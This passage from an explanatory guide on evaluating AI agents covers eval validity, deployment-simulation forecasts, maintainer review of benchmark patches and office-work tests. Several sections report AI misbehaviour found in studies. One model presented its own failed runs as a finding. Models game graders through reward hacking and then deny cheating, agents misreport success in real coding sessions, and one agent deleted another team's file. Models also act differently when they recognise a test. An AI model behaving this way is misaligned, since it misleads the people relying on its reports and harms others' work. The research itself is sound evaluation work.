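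Among respondents with autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to go live without human review, or were working towards this, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The two surveys questioned different self-selected groups, so part of the fall may reflect who answered. The 61% figure counts organisations with at least one such failure, so an organisation that releases daily, even with better tests, has many more chances to be counted than one that releases twice a year.

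## Do eval scores predict how an agent performs in use?

An agent can pass its tests and still disappoint customers even if nobody has overfitted it. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 90% of its development tasks and 90% of its sealed tasks, where simulated customers ask for one thing at a time. Real customers change their minds, send photographs and ask about two orders at once, and the agent handles only 75% of their conversations correctly. It would still score 90% on new tasks from the same simulator. Researchers call this a problem of validity, because the score is accurate for the simulated tasks but those tasks differ from the shop's actual work.

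A score with limited validity can still be useful. If live results are always about 15 points below the offline score, the shop can't claim a 90% success rate from an offline score of 90%, but it can still use the score to pick the better of two versions. The problem would be more serious if versions that gained ten points offline did no better with customers.

### Checking scores against live results

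For each release, the shop can record the change in the offline score and the change in the live success rate, ideally from an A/B test. After ten releases, the developers can count how often the two moved in the same direction. If the offline score were unrelated to the live success rate, the directions would match in at least nine releases about 1% of the time, and in at least eight about 5% of the time.

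A correlation also uses the size of each change, but noise in either measurement weakens it. Suppose the real changes between releases have a standard deviation of 3 points and are the same offline and in live use. The shop measures the live change with 1,770 sessions per version. The table shows the correlation the shop should expect and roughly how many releases it needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

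| Offline tasks | Expected correlation | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 | 38 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 8 |

With 50 tasks and one release a month, the shop would need about three years to confirm that a perfectly valid eval works. By then it would probably have changed the tasks, the graders and the model. A release gate makes the check even harder, because the shop never learns how customers would have reacted to the versions it rejected.

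These difficulties probably help explain why companies publish few such comparisons. The live data are also private, and a company has little to gain from showing that its tests didn't predict how its agent performed in use.

A quicker check is to compare kinds of request within one release. If the agent scores 95% offline on damaged goods and 60% on gift returns, it should also do worse on gift returns in live sessions. This tests whether the suite finds the agent's weak points, but not whether offline improvements carry over to live use.

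### Evals built from real conversations

OpenAI has compared its forecasts with live results over several releases of ChatGPT's models. The comparison covers unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and not success at tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million conversations and the following method:

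1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an LLM judge count how often each unwanted behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
4. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because the new model writes only one reply, nobody has to guess how the user would have responded to it.

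The researchers looked at behaviours whose live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests were right in only seven of the same 13, about what guessing would achieve. Those tests also used prompts from real conversations, but OpenAI had selected ones that had caused trouble before. An eval built from real data may therefore still predict poorly if its sample over-represents old failures.

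The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some behaviours are always much more common than others, so a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates might also correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than such a forecast. It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

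In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their typical forecast of how often a behavior would occur after release was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, wrong by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live systems, and estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had copied the live system perfectly.

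The researchers also used the same judge before and after release. A judge that missed a certain kind of lie would miss it both times, so the forecast would still look accurate.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change live systems. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same role. A second language model simulated the tools' replies. When it had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool replies, the simulation's win rate against a model trying to tell simulated runs from real ones rose from 11.6% to 49.5%. A rate of 50% would mean that the model was guessing.

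Outside researchers can also apply the method using public data, but with less precision. When OpenAI started from 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat dataset, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI notes that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models.

The shop could take 500 random conversations, cut each one off after a customer's message, and grade the agent's next action. This is the decision test described earlier, applied to ordinary traffic instead of known failures. A sample of this size would have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.6% of next actions at least once, but it could easily miss much rarer faults. The test also can't show how errors build up over the rest of a conversation.

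### Code that passes tests but not review

SWE-bench Verified grades a patch, a proposed change to a program's code, by running automated tests. In real projects, maintainers deciding whether to accept a patch also consider whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency.

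The adjustment was based on 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so a model with 34% of its patches approved received an adjusted score of 50%. The agents' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

Some patches failed review only because of their style, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. The tests rarely rejected acceptable patches. For 27 tasks, the maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found an acceptable one for only one task.

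This is strong evidence that the test scores overstated how many patches were ready to use, but the evidence that they overstated progress is much weaker. Adjusted success under the maintainers' standard rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

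The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, which a human programmer would normally have. Better instructions about a project's conventions might therefore close part of the gap. The newest agent in the comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for the models of late 2026.

### Benchmarks and office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested newer models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each of six models received about as much background as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

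Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They say a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

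An agent can meet 65% of the criteria on average and still produce almost no usable work. If a task has ten criteria and the agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. With a 95% chance per criterion, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of the six models tested, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard for employees. Hong and colleagues give several reasons for gaps between benchmark results and performance at work: benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, they favour work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. These explanations are plausible, but a test with 11 tasks at one organisation cannot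 show how much each contributes.

An eval can also use a customer's standard directly. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models do substantially better on it than their predecessors, so a low score doesn't rule out rapid progress.

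### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

An agent can also get a misleading score through reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, if one of the shop's graders checks only that a support ticket has the status "resolved", an agent could pass by marking the ticket resolved while the customer is still waiting for a refund.

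Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In test results for 20 models that the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes the tasks as ordinary. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared storage, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

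Cheating can greatly inflate scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and some models' scores were up to five times too high.

Pass rates can also rank models in the wrong order when some models cheat more than others. Suppose one model passes 80% of the shop's tasks and cheats in 1% of those passes, while another passes 85% and cheats in 20% of them. Excluding the passes that involved cheating, their success rates are about 79% and 68%, so a shop that looked only at the pass rates would pick the worse model.

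Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked. Human reviewers and LLM judges can miss cheating too. Efroni's benchmark therefore builds known shortcuts into its tasks, so code can detect when an agent takes one. Wahi's deliberately unsolvable cases serve the same purpose.

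Similar behaviour occurs outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's because the studies covered different models and counted different behaviour.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Realistic data can make tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of traditional test material.

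### When nearly every task passes

An eval set is saturated when the agent passes all the tasks that can be solved. It still works as a regression eval, but it can no longer measure improvement. Shortly before saturation, only the hardest tasks remain, and Anthropic points out that a large gain in ability may then raise the score only slightly.

Qodo's short coding tests missed Claude Opus 4.5's gains on longer work. Qodo saw the improvement much more clearly after it built new evals in which the model worked as an agent.

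Short tasks can hide such a gain, as the earlier formula for compounding errors shows. Suppose a new model raises the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.5%, and any error ruins the task.

| Length of task | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds | Tasks needed to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 95.1% | 97.5% | About 470 |
| 50 steps | 60.5% | 77.8% | About 56 |

The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons and 80% power. A team with 100 short tasks would probably conclude that the new model was no better, although it would fail little more than half as many long tasks as the old model. When its scores approach 100%, the shop should therefore add longer conversations, such as one in which a customer returns three items bought with two different cards.

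A high pass rate is a better guide to performance in use when the test applies the same standard as real work. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.
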